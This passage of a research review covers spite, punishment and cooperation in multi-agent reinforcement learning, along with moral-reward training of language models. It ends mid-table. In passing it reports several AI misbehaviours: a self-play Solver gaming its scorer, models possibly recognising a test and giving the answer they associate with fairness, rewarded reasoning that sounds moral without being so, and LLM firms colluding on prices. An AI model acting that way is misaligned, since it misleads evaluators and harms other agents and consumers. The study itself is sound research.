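These results also suggest roughly how much performance might be lost by following Macé and colleagues' advice to replace zero-sum games with other tasks. Most of the improvement came from imitation, and the models that imitated non-game reasoning did almost as well in three cases and much better in the fourth. The last stage, in which the model was rewarded for winning, added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. However, the non-game problems came with known answers, whereas games can be generated without limit and scored by their own rules. The comparison also didn't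 include models trained by reinforcement learning on cooperative or mixed-motive games.

Li and colleagues describe the negotiation games as trades between players with private valuations. People who value things differently can often both gain from a trade, but every game in this collection ends with one winner and one loser or with a draw. If victory goes to whoever gains more, a player should refuse a trade that gives it 3 points and its partner 5, even though both would be better off. The format turns a situation where players could cooperate into a contest, as scoring by the lead did in the Stag Hunt.

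Both papers' main results report reasoning scores and win rates. They don't test how the models later behave when they could cooperate with others or harm them. The closest result is from Liu and colleagues, whose model won 84.0% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash in Truth and Deception, a game it had not trained on, up from 49.6% before training. But an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the model won 75.5%, so much of the gain may come from learning to follow the rules and play competently. Winning a game about deception also doesn't show that a model would deceive anyone outside the game. A more direct test would give the same model, before and after self-play, a chance to give up some reward just to lower someone else's.

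Other researchers have changed the game so that it is no longer purely adversarial, mainly to keep training productive. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one model alternate between the roles of Challenger, which wrote instructions, and Solver, which responded to them. A separate model scored the responses, and the Challenger's reward was the negative of the Solver's average score.

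In some runs the exchange degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one scoring model, for example, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not this was helpful. They therefore added a second score, for the quality of the whole exchange, to both roles' rewards. The Challenger still gained when the Solver's first score was low, but both roles now gained from a clear instruction with a useful answer. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. The final model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original model when training included the quality score and 40.1% when it didn't, so the main benefit was stability.

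*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changed the adversary's reward more fundamentally. One model designs a training environment and a hint, then tries to solve the environment with and without the hint. The designer's reward is the solver's average score with the hint minus its average score without it. If the solver averages 0.8 with the hint and 0.3 without it, the designer receives 0.5. An impossible environment gives 0 in both cases, so the designer receives nothing for it, whereas an ordinary adversary would get its highest reward when the solver fails completely.

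The designer in *SPADE* still benefits when the solver fails without help, but only if help would have made a difference. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this method beat the best alternative with a fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points across eight benchmarks. This is encouraging for Macé and colleagues' proposals, since a reward that gives the designer nothing for pure obstruction also produced better training. Like the others, though, *SPADE* measured ability and not how the model treats other agents.

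### Comparing a model with itself

Many language models now learn by a method that looks like ranking but usually gives no reason to harm anyone. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. *SPADE* gives the formula for the *advantage* of answer i, which determines how strongly training reinforces it:

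Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If half the answers earn 1 and half earn 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct answers get an advantage of 1 and wrong ones get −1. An answer gets a higher advantage when the others are worse. But the answers are separate attempts by one model, and nothing it writes in one attempt can lower the reward of another, so it can't learn to gain by harming the other attempts.

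The average serves as a *baseline*, a number subtracted from the reward to make learning less noisy. Li and colleagues explain that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected update if the baseline doesn't depend on the model's actions. This is because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total. The effect of subtracting the same number from every answer's reward therefore averages to zero.

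GRPO includes an answer's own reward, rᵢ, in the group's average, which only shrinks the update slightly. In a group of G answers, rᵢ minus the group's average equals (G − 1) / G times the difference between rᵢ and the average of the other answers. Dividing by the standard deviation mainly changes how much each prompt counts.

A group-relative method can still train a model to harm another agent if harming that agent raises the model's reward. Kuba and colleagues used group averages as baselines for both the Challenger and the Solver. Because the Challenger's reward was the negative of the Solver's score, the Challenger would have benefited from the Solver's failures with any baseline.

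The argument also fails if the attempts can affect each other, for example when several copies of a model work in the same environment and can delete each other's files. The group's average then depends on what each copy does, and the calculation for small populations applies again. Before the division by the standard deviation, a copy that gives up 1 point to destroy 5 of another copy's points raises its own advantage if the group has fewer than six copies. In a group of eight, it would have to destroy more than 7.

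## Punishment in trained groups: norm enforcement or spite

Selecting agents by their own returns removes one reason to harm rivals, but agents in a social dilemma may still need a way to respond to defectors. An agent that fires the fining beam at those who strip a patch of apples can protect the harvest for everyone, but a spiteful agent may fire at the same targets only because they are in range. If most agents nearby are over-harvesters, it is hard to distinguish norm enforcement from spite by counting hits alone.

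### Why cooperators need a way to respond

A developer could avoid this ambiguity by removing every means of punishment, but cooperators would then be easy to exploit. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) measured this exploitation in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. They used Coins, a game where any coin is worth 1 point but taking a coin of the partner's color makes the partner lose 2. Against a defector, an agent that always cooperated earned 58 points less than a defector would have. The defector earned 41 points more against this agent than it would have by cooperating.

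Cooperators can sometimes protect themselves by leaving. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which either agent could cut the link between them, leaving both with no reward for that step. One agent always cooperated. When the link was permanent, or when the agents could cut it only every second step, the other agent learned to exploit the cooperator. When they could cut it every step, cooperation dipped about halfway through training and then recovered.

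However, leaving only reinforced cooperation that the agents were already learning. It also helps little in Harvest, where refusing to deal with an over-harvester doesn't keep it away from the apples.

Fines can influence such an agent, but someone has to pay to impose them. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which ten agents can each pay 1 point to add 3 to a pot that all participants share equally. If all ten take part, each contributor gets back only 0.3 of the point they paid, so defecting saves 0.7. A punisher contributes and also pays 0.35 per defector to take 2 points from each, so a single punisher is enough to make defecting worse than contributing.

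With three defectors, however, the punisher earns 1.05 less than a contributor who leaves the punishing to someone else, which is called *second-order free-riding*. Learning shifts agents from punishing to only contributing, and once the punishers are gone, defection spreads. Dong and colleagues show that cooperation can last, at least from some starting points, if punishers also fine contributors who don't punish. It can also last if contributors tend to copy whatever most other contributors do about punishing.

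### Paying agents to punish

A bounty is a simpler way to make punishment worthwhile. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) trained groups of five agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. They ran each experiment 20 times. After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), an agent from another pair (third-party punishment), or either. The punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3.

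An agent that punished a defector received a bounty of either 7 points, for a net loss of 3, or 12 points, for a net gain of 2. Agents also had public reputations, which rose when they cooperated or punished defectors and fell when they defected or punished cooperators. In some versions, agents chose partners by reputation. Every population learned to punish and to cooperate with the larger bounty, but none learned to do either with the smaller one, even when a good reputation could attract more partners.

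Agents that could punish only their own partners began by punishing many cooperators. After about 140 episodes they started to learn that punishing defectors was profitable, and cooperation rose quickly around episode 350. By the end they punished rarely, and only defectors. Third-party punishers produced more cooperation, and sooner, but they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors became rare before these agents had seen enough of them to learn to distinguish them from cooperators.

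Spite is a poor explanation for these mistakes. The agents learned only from their own rewards, and the points they had to give up would have deterred even a very spiteful agent. At a social weight of −1, the most spiteful value Levine allows, an agent counts another's loss as an equal gain, so giving up 10 points to destroy 3 still leaves it 7 points worse off.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, used a bounty to teach agents to avoid a poisonous berry. Populations of 12 agents, playing eight at a time, ate 24 types of berry worth 4 points each. An agent that ate the poisonous type began to get only 1 point per berry 100 steps later. Without a rule against eating it, agents never learned to avoid it, because the effect came so late.

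In another version, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent by changing its color in the other agents' view. An agent lost 20 points when it fired the beam, and the target it hit lost 35. If the target was marked, the agent that hit it received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked targets, then to hit marked ones, and only after that to avoid the poisonous berry.

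Köster and colleagues then added a "silly rule" that also marked agents for eating one harmless berry. This rule helped agents avoid the poison and raised the group's total reward in the middle of training, probably because it gave them more practice punishing violations. It also seems to have made punishment more accurate, since some populations with only the useful rule relapsed into hitting unmarked agents, while those with both rules did not.

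Eating the harmless berry hurts nobody and earns no more than eating any other berry. The agents therefore aimed the beam according to the mark rather than the damage done or the target's lead. But a net gain of 15 points would attract an envious or spiteful agent as well as a purely selfish one. Punishers also have no reason to want violations to end, because they earn more bounties in a group that keeps breaking the rule.

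### Learning what the group disapproves of

In both bounty experiments, the researchers decided what counted as a violation. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents learned this from one another's behavior. Every hit with a "zapping" beam was public. Each agent trained a classifier, a network that predicted from an agent's view of a potential target whether the group would zap it. Agents then received a small bonus for zapping when the predicted probability was at least 1/2, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it was lower.

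In one of the two games, 16 agents can replant berries in red, green or blue. Each color grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by agreeing on one. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. The other game is a version of Cleanup in which agents must agree on which of two types of pollution to clean. In both games, an agent's color shows what it last planted or cleaned, and an agent that only eats can turn grey. One zap freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterward takes 10 points from the target and removes it for another 25 steps.

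In 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of Cleanup, agents with the classifier coordinated better and earned more than ordinary agents, even after subtracting zap penalties. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in Cleanup, so the benefit must have come from how the agents used the beam rather than from zapping less.

In the berry game, Vinitsky and colleagues compared how likely agents of each color were to be hit, and found that the classifier strengthened the pressure to plant the dominant color. Hits on grey agents are hard to interpret. A grey agent has recently eaten, so it may be ahead or about to compete for the next berry, and an enforcer, an envious agent and a selfish competitor could all have reason to hit it. Hits on agents that plant a minority color are better evidence of a norm, since planting doesn't earn the planter any immediate reward.

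The norm could be a bad one. Agents amplified whatever pattern of zapping arose by chance early in training, and some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. The researchers also had to stop updating the classifier partway through training, because when it kept learning in the Cleanup game, the group's return rose and then fell. One possible reason is that agents still zapped cooperators by accident after most free-riding had stopped, which trained the classifier to predict disapproval of cooperation.

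### When people punish cooperators

People sometimes punish cooperators on purpose. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with groups in many parts of the world. Participants chose how much to contribute to a common pot and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. In some places, they punished almost only free-riders. In others, they punished high contributors about as much as low contributors, and in some of these the option to punish did not improve cooperation. This *antisocial punishment* was more common in countries with weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation.

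Envy of others' earnings explains this behavior poorly. Everyone receives the same share of the pot, so before any punishment a high contributor earns less than someone who gave less. A low contributor who punishes a high contributor is therefore usually punishing someone who has earned less. Revenge for earlier punishment and resentment of people who make others look selfish are more plausible motives. Dasgupta and Musolesi add that where people choose partners by reputation, someone may punish competitors strategically, to look better by comparison.

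### Punishing no more than necessary

Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent whose retaliation is limited by design. They trained two policies, a cooperative one on both players' total reward and a selfish one on the player's own reward. In a game with a new partner, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner deviates from that policy, the agent simulates the rest of the game with and without the deviation and adds the partner's estimated gain to a running total.

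Once that total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for just long enough to make the partner lose more than its gain multiplied by a factor the designer chooses, then returns to cooperating. For example, if the partner gained 3 points, the factor is 1.5, and each step of selfish play makes the partner lose half a point, the retaliation lasts ten steps because the partner must lose more than 4.5 points.

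The table shows average results in Coins. The last agent listed, Grim Trigger, switches permanently to selfish play as soon as its partner departs from the cooperative policy.

| Agent | Reward when playing a copy of itself | Reward lost by not defecting against a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
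| Retaliates, then returns | 63 | 16 | 33 |
| Grim Trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only the agent that retaliates and then returns to cooperating made cooperation the better choice for its partner. It also did so in a version of Pong where scoring a point takes 2 from the opponent. Grim Trigger failed because it treats any unexpected move as a defection, even one that gains the partner nothing, so two Grim Trigger agents soon stop cooperating. In Coins, a selfish learner trained against the retaliating agent learned to cooperate, while one trained against an agent that always cooperated learned to exploit it.

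This agent avoids second-order free-riding because retaliating only means playing selfishly for a while. However, it must be able to estimate its partner's rewards and simulate the game. This approach is also harder to adapt to larger groups, where playing selfishly would hurt cooperators along with the defector.

### Four tests of motive

To tell deterrence from envy or spite, a developer has to create situations where these motives lead to different behavior. In the table, a *norm enforcer* is an agent that punishes violations to prevent more of them.

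| Situation | Norm enforcer | Envious agent | Spiteful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violator is behind and a rule-keeper is ahead | Fines the violator | Fines the rule-keeper | Fines both |
| A fine can no longer change anyone's behavior | Stops | Fines anyone far enough ahead | Keeps fining |
| Larger fines cost the user more | Picks the cheapest one that deters | Pays for more until the gap closes | Pays for more as long as the extra harm is worth the price |
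| A cooperator with an average score is in range | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Fires |

No single row is decisive. An agent may hit cooperators because it hasn't learned to recognize them, or because removing a competitor leaves it more apples. It may keep punishing on the last step out of habit if it can't tell that the episode is about to end. An agent that has always received a bounty may pass the first and last tests for the bounty alone, so a developer should also test it where punishing violators brings no profit.

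### Fining the lucky

The first test has to separate having more points from having broken a rule. Suppose that in Harvest the rule is never to take the last apple in a patch, and that each agent in a group of five has 10 points. In separate trials, a developer could have one agent either keep or break the rule and either receive or not receive a windfall of 10 points that has no effect on the apples. The developer would adjust the scores so that a violator without the windfall also has 10 points.

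The next table shows how much another agent gains or loses by fining this target. It uses the beam's usual effects, a loss of 1 point for the user and 50 for the target, and ignores smoothing. The norm enforcer cares only about its own apples, and fining a violator saves it 3 apples. The envious agent has α = 5, and the spiteful agent has a social weight of −0.1.

| Target | Norm enforcer | Envious agent | Spiteful agent |
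|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the rule, no windfall | −1 | −4.75 | +4 |
| Kept the rule, windfall | −1 | +7.75 | +4 |
| Broke the rule, no windfall | +2 | −4.75 | +4 |
| Broke the rule, windfall | +2 | +7.75 | +4 |

As calculated earlier, the envious agent loses 4.75 points by firing and saves 1.25 for each point of the target's lead, so the windfall alone makes the fine worthwhile.

Real agents may have mixed motives, so the developer should compare fining rates instead of looking for a perfect match. Suppose an agent fines 5% of ordinary rule-keepers, 30% of lucky rule-keepers and 60% of violators without a windfall. Breaking the rule raises the fining rate by 55 percentage points, and luck raises it by 25. The agent enforces the rule, but it also punishes others for being ahead. A high rate for ordinary rule-keepers would suggest spite or poor aim.

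Training history can confuse even this comparison. If the agents that pulled ahead during training were nearly always over-harvesters, a norm enforcer may have learned to treat a large lead as a sign of a violation, and would then fine the lucky agent by mistake. A developer could let the agent see both the windfall and the untouched patch, then check whether it stops fining lucky rule-keepers after some experience with windfalls, which an envious agent would have no reason to do.

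### What researchers have tested so far

In the Take apples game of Hughes and colleagues, envious agents destroyed a luckier agent's apples. This comes closest to the windfall test, but the game has no rule to break, so it can't show whether an agent would prefer to punish a violator.

The bounty experiments do include rules. Köster and colleagues and Dasgupta and Musolesi tracked how often agents punished targets that had done nothing wrong. Neither study varied the target's payoff lead separately from its behavior. Dasgupta and Musolesi could partly separate the two without a new experiment, because partners who both defect get equal payoffs in that round. A norm enforcer should still punish its partner, whereas an agent motivated by envy over that round's payoffs would have no reason to.

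Lerer and Peysakhovich designed their agent to limit its retaliation and then stop. Their results show that such an agent can sustain cooperation, but they don't show that agents would learn this restraint by themselves. None of the four punishment experiments tested whether agents that had learned to punish would stop once punishment could no longer change anyone's behavior.

The 2025 and 2026 language-model experiments described earlier didn't include these tests either. Chen's models couldn't pay to take points away from anyone, and defecting against a rival also protected Tonini and Galke's agents from exploitation. The windfall test would be easy to adapt for such models, since a developer can describe each case in a prompt and let the model impose a fine at a stated price. But a model might recognize the standard experiment and give the answer it has learned to associate with fairness,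 so the developer should also hide the choice inside a longer task.

Asking a model why it punished someone would provide weaker evidence. According to the review of revenge that Macé and colleagues cite, people asked to justify their revenge say they wanted to deter future harm, but some evidence suggests they make up this reason afterward. A language model trained on human writing could easily offer the same justification. Macé and colleagues suggest examining the reasoning behind an AI system's punishments more directly, though it isn't yet clear how reliable such methods would be.

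### When punishment becomes an end in itself

Vengefulness is harder to detect than envy or generalized spite. A vengeful agent fines violators but not lucky rule-keepers, so it passes the windfall test. It also spares cooperators, but it differs from a norm enforcer in how much it punishes and when it stops.

Suppose a vengeful agent has a social weight of −0.1 toward violators and zero toward everyone else. It can give up 0.1 points to impose a 4-point fine, which is enough to deter the violator, or 1 point to impose a 50-point fine. The larger fine deters no better, so a norm enforcer would choose the smaller one and save 0.9 points. The vengeful agent chooses the larger fine because, leaving aside the benefits of deterrence, it gains 4 points from that fine and only 0.3 from the smaller one.

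The second sign, punishing when it can no longer do any good, is less reliable than it looks. If agents know that a norm enforcer never fines anyone on the last step, they can strip the apples then without being fined. A policy of punishing every violation, including those on the last step, may deter more of them. Macé and colleagues mention the possibility of training AI systems to punish in an "updateless" way, which means choosing the policy that works best when judged in advance and following it even when a particular punishment no longer helps. They think this could be difficult in practice.

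An agent that punishes on the last step may be carrying out a useful threat. To rule this out, a developer would have to make sure that nobody could have known about the threat beforehand and that nobody, including the target, will ever learn of the punishment. The threat then can't have deterred anyone, so an agent that still gives up reward to punish a violator probably values the harm itself, unless it is acting out of habit.

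A developer could also let agents choose between fining a violator and putting up a fence that keeps it away from the patch without lowering its score, with both options taking the same amount from the punisher's own score. If both protect the apples equally well, a norm enforcer has no reason to prefer the fine. An agent that repeatedly chooses the fine, even after learning that the fence works, is showing something close to vengefulness. Unlike the last-step test, this one works in the middle of a game, so the agent doesn't need to recognize that the game is ending.

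Training can favor vengefulness without anyone intending it. Vinitsky and colleagues' bonus rewards an agent for each zap the classifier labels as approved, whether or not the zap prevents anything. An agent that came to value such zaps for their own sake would score well in training. Macé and colleagues add that training may more easily produce a simple preference for punishing wrongdoers than a strategy of predicting what each punishment will achieve. As noted earlier, training also does not weaken threats that agents never carry out.

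A developer could instead reward agents for a drop in violations, so that an agent gains as much from preventing a violation as from punishing a violator until it stops. But this reward would depend on what other agents do much later, which brings back the credit assignment problem. Bounties work quickly because they reward the punisher immediately.

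## Moral rewards for language-model agents

Designers can train a language model by rewarding it for obeying a moral rule, regardless of the consequences. This reward, a score based on a moral theory, replaces the wins and losses of zero-sum self-play. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used rewards of this kind that were simple enough to check by hand. They changed the model's weights, whereas other researchers wrote a social value orientation into a prompt.

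### Two moral rewards in one small game

The model was Gemma2-2b-it, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. It learned with PPO in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 4 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player, and 1 each for mutual defection. Before each move, the model received a prompt with these payoffs and both players' previous moves, and it answered "action1" to cooperate or "action2" to defect. The prompt didn't name the game, so that the model would not simply repeat what it had already learned about the Prisoner's Dilemma from text. The model was also asked which action would achieve the highest score, so a moral reward had to train it to give up points despite this instruction.

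The main opponents were a fixed tit-for-tat player and a second language model that was learning at the same time. Tennant and colleagues also tried opponents that always cooperated, always defected or moved at random. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, with five runs for each reward. An answer that was neither action received −6. Otherwise, the model received one of four rewards:

- *Game*: its own payoff.
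- *Utilitarian*: the sum of both players' payoffs.
- *Deontological*: −3 for defecting if the opponent cooperated in the previous round, and 0 in every other case.
- *Game + deontological*: its own payoff, minus 3 for the same violation.

The table shows what each choice earns. Where there are two numbers, the first applies if the opponent cooperates in the current round and the second if it defects.

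| Opponent's last move | Model's choice | Game | Utilitarian | Deontological | Game + deontological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperate | 3 or 0 | 6 or 4 | 0 | 3 or 0 |
| Cooperated | Defect | 4 or 1 | 4 or 2 | −3 | 1 or −2 |
| Defected | Cooperate | 3 or 0 | 6 or 4 | 0 | 3 or 0 |
| Defected | Defect | 4 or 1 | 4 or 2 | 0 | 4 or 1 |

The utilitarian reward gives the opponent's payoff a social weight of 1, three times what this game requires for cooperation. Cooperating earns 2 more than defecting whatever the opponent does. Even against a player that always defects, cooperating gives a total of 4 instead of 2, but the defector gets all 4 points, so the reward leaves the agent open to exploitation. A farsighted utilitarian agent might still retaliate, since defecting for one round lowers the total by 2 and every later round of mutual cooperation would raise it by 2. The agent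 could learn this only if its training linked a move to later rewards.

The deontological rule forbids exploiting a cooperator. It permits retaliation against a defector but does not reward it, because both choices earn 0 after a defection. When the game payoff is added, the best immediate choice is always to copy the opponent's last move, which is tit-for-tat. This holds only if the penalty is larger than the gain from exploiting a cooperator. If exploitation earned 7 instead of 4, it would gain 4 points over cooperating, and the penalty of 3 would no longer prevent it.

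### How the tuned models played

Models trained on the game payoff learned to defect nearly 100% of the time, which was a poor strategy against tit-for-tat. If a tit-for-tat opponent starts by cooperating, five rounds of cooperation earn 15 points and five rounds of defection earn 8. The models probably learned from the payoff of each round separately. If so, the utilitarian models could not have discovered the long-term value of retaliation either.

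The utilitarian models learned to cooperate with a tit-for-tat opponent. The deontological models learned not to defect against a cooperator, and succeeded nearly 100% of the time. They also came to prefer cooperation in general, which their reward did not require.

The models with the combined reward rarely broke the rule but cooperated only about half the time. Tennant and colleagues started each episode from random previous moves, which may explain the result. Two tit-for-tat players that start this way both cooperate forever in a quarter of cases, both defect forever in another quarter, and take turns exploiting each other in the remaining half. On average, they cooperate 50% of the time. Neither player ever breaks the rule against exploitation, even when they take turns exploiting each other, because the rule refers to the opponent's previous move and not its current one.

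When two models learned together, the utilitarian and combined rewards led to slightly more defection. The other two gave similar results to before.

Another experiment tested whether moral training can remove a harmful strategy. The models learned from the game payoff for 500 episodes and then from either the utilitarian or the deontological reward for another 500. They unlearned defection "to some extent" but did not become as cooperative during training as models that had received moral rewards from the start. They also had only half as much moral training, so the selfish phase may not be the cause of this difference. In later tests on matrix games, they played much like the models trained only on moral rewards.

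One difference appeared in a prompt that gave the opponent's last move but no payoffs. Models trained only on the deontological reward were more likely than chance to answer cooperation with cooperation, while those that had first learned to be selfish were more likely than chance to answer defection with defection. The rule allows both responses, so the second result is not a return to selfishness, but it shows that models that obey the same rule can still act differently in cases the rule doesn't cover.

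### Transfer to other matrix games

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models in four other games against an opponent that moved at random. They renamed cooperation "action3" and defection "action4". The Stag Hunt and Chicken have the structures described earlier. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones. In Defective Coordination, both players do best when they choose the action labeled as defection.

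The table lists the two players' total payoff for each outcome, then the average total for each of the model's choices if the opponent cooperates half the time.

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Model cooperates | Model defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
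| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

The utilitarian models almost always cooperated in all five games. In the first four, no policy gives a higher average total than cooperating, so a model that maximizes the total would behave the same as one that cooperates whatever the payoffs. The two would behave differently only in Defective Coordination, where the utilitarian models kept cooperating even though this gives a quarter of the total they could have expected from defecting. Tennant and colleagues suggest that training in the Prisoner's Dilemma had biased these models toward cooperation regardless of the moral goal.

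They scored the models by *moral regret*, the gap between the highest possible moral reward and the reward a model received. On the utilitarian measure, the tuned models did best in Chicken, second best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and worse in the other three games. The random opponent alone could explain this pattern. Against a random opponent, an agent that always cooperates gets 90% of the highest possible combined payoff in Chicken, 83% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 69% in the Stag Hunt, 50% in Bach or Stravinsky and 13% in Defective Coordination.

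The deontological models almost never broke their rule in any game. After a defection they mostly defected, although they had come to prefer cooperation during training. Obeying the rule has a drawback in Defective Coordination, where it forbids the only action that could earn both players 4 points.

Other tests show that the models relied on labels and positions. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish models appeared very moral and the moral ones appeared worse, because each kept choosing the word it had learned to choose. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. The models could handle payoffs written as sentences. But when the prompt gave no payoffs and asked, for example, whether to clean the house with a flatmate or wait for the flatmate to clean it alone, their choices became closer to random,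 though they still leaned somewhat toward the behavior they had learned.

### Rewarding the reasoning

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, argue that this kind of transfer is weak evidence that a model has learned a moral framework, because the training was long and the test games resembled the training game. The results with swapped labels support this argument. An and Du's method rewards a model for its reasoning as well as its decision.

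An and Du used 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 reason through every dilemma from utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethics viewpoints and choose an action under each viewpoint. They then trained Qwen-3-4B with GRPO, the group-relative method described earlier. On unseen dilemmas, Qwen's alignment score rose by 0.757 for the utilitarian framework and 0.450 for the deontological one.

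These gains are not shares of decisions. An and Du first measure how well the model's choices match each framework, giving a number s between 0 and 1, and then convert the three numbers into scores that sum to 1:

score for one framework = exp(s / τ) / sum of exp(s / τ) over all three

A smaller value of the constant τ magnifies the differences. If the matches are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, the first framework scores 0.38 at τ = 1 and 0.79 at τ = 0.1. The largest possible gain at τ = 1 would be about 0.42, so the reported gain of 0.757 must have used a smaller τ. The model's choices may have changed less dramatically.

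The test is broader than a set of matrix games, but it has a milder form of the same weakness. The training and test dilemmas come from one collection and share a format. The first of the two actions matches the deontological choice in 74.7% of the test dilemmas, so a model could do fairly well by favoring that action. Since no other agent responds to the model's decisions, the test can't show whether the model would stay moral while a partner exploits it.

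*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) combined the two approaches. Three larger models played the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat for up to 200 episodes. Some learned from the game payoff alone, while others also received either a moral reward for their actions, as in Tennant and colleagues' combined reward, or a judge model's score for their moral reasoning.

Singh then gave the models 30 short scenarios about matters such as corruption, loyalty and scarce medicine. Each scenario offered four choices rated for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and fairness. The table shows the average rating of the models' choices on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is more ethical.

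| Training reward | Gemma-2, 27 billion parameters | Gemma-2, 9 billion | Llama-3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| Game payoff | 0.046 | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| Payoff and moral actions | 0.035 | 0.072 | 0.065 |
| Payoff and moral reasoning | 0.032 | 0.067 | 0.072 |

Moral rewards improved the largest model's score slightly, but the 9-billion-parameter model did worse after every kind of training. Llama improved even when it trained on its own payoff. All the scores are low and there were only 30 scenarios, so these differences are weak evidence that moral training in a Prisoner's Dilemma makes a model less harmful elsewhere. Both moral rewards also lowered the largest model's accuracy on a separate test of moral judgment by 11.5 percentage points. Moral training more clearly helped the largest model resist prompts that told it to adopt an unethical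 persona. These prompts worsened its score by 0.162 without moral training and by about 0.03 with it, though playing a named fictional villain still had a considerable effect.

Singh also warns that rewarding moral reasoning may teach a model to sound moral without acting that way. The judge gave a two-billion-parameter model nearly the same score every time, so the model could learn little about its choices. A model that receives more varied scores could still learn to get high scores by, for instance, naming ethical theories. Singh did not check the judge's scores against human opinions.

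### Fine-tuning on economic utilities

Besides reinforcement learning, developers can use supervised fine-tuning to give a model a preference, by training it to reproduce correct answers. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) calculated the best choices under explicit utility functions and trained GPT-4o on those choices and the reasoning behind them. They trained one version on the choices of *homo economicus*, who maximizes their own payoff, and another on those of *homo moralis*, who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

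The economists Alger and Weibull introduced the second preference. In its simplest form, with a weight κ between 0 and 1, it is

utility = (1 − κ) × own reward + κ × own reward if the other player did the same

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating with a cooperator gives 3 and defecting gives 4 − 3κ. Against a defector, cooperating gives 3κ and defecting gives 1. Cooperation is better in both cases once κ exceeds 1/3, the same threshold as for the social weight. But this player never counts the partner's reward. It avoids defecting because it gives weight to the reward it would get itself if the partner defected too.

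The training data came from trust games, ultimatum games and Prisoner's Dilemmas in which one player moves first. The original GPT-4o tended to cooperate more than a payoff maximizer would and responded little to changes in the payoffs. Both tuned versions followed their intended preferences more consistently.

Lu and colleagues then tested the models on problems unlike these games. Both tuned models answered that a self-driving car should save the larger number of people. Consistent with the two utilities, the economicus model's stated willingness to buy such a car fell when family members would be riding in it, while the moralis model's answer did not depend on who the passengers were.

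The results from a pricing game fit less well. Two firms repeatedly set prices, and the prompts encouraged either collusion or competition. With the collusive prompt, the original GPT-4o set prices close to the monopoly level, the economicus model set them somewhat lower, and the moralis model set the lowest, though still above the competitive level. With the competitive prompt, the economicus model charged the competitive price and the moralis model charged well below that.

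If the moral utility applies only to the two firms' profits, *homo moralis* should collude more readily than *homo economicus*, because the monopoly price is the one that would earn a firm the most if its rival charged it too. The tuned model instead set very low prices. It may have counted the customers' interests as well, or it may have learned a loose association between morality and low prices. A spiteful firm would also accept lower profit to reduce its rival's, so prices alone don't show which motive, if any, the model had.

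### When the moral choice costs points

These training methods matter only if models don't already behave morally when doing so lowers their payoff. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested nine models without training them. The models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or a public goods game, described either in neutral terms or in a story where defecting meant misreporting earnings to a business partner, violating users' privacy or polluting. Each model faced one opponent that always cooperated and one that always defected. In some runs, the game ended early if the model earned too little.

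In the privacy story, two companies compete for users. If 100 users are available, each company gets 50 when both respect privacy. A company that alone violates it gets 75 and leaves the other 25. If both violate it, a scandal leaves them with 30 each. Violating privacy therefore gains a company 25 users if its rival respects privacy and 5 if its rival also violates it.

The table shows five of the nine models. The morality score is the share of rounds in which the model cooperated, or the share of its money that it contributed. The last column shows how closely each move matched the opponent's previous one.

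| Model | Morality, neutral game | Morality, moral story | Match with opponent, moral story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 52.7% |
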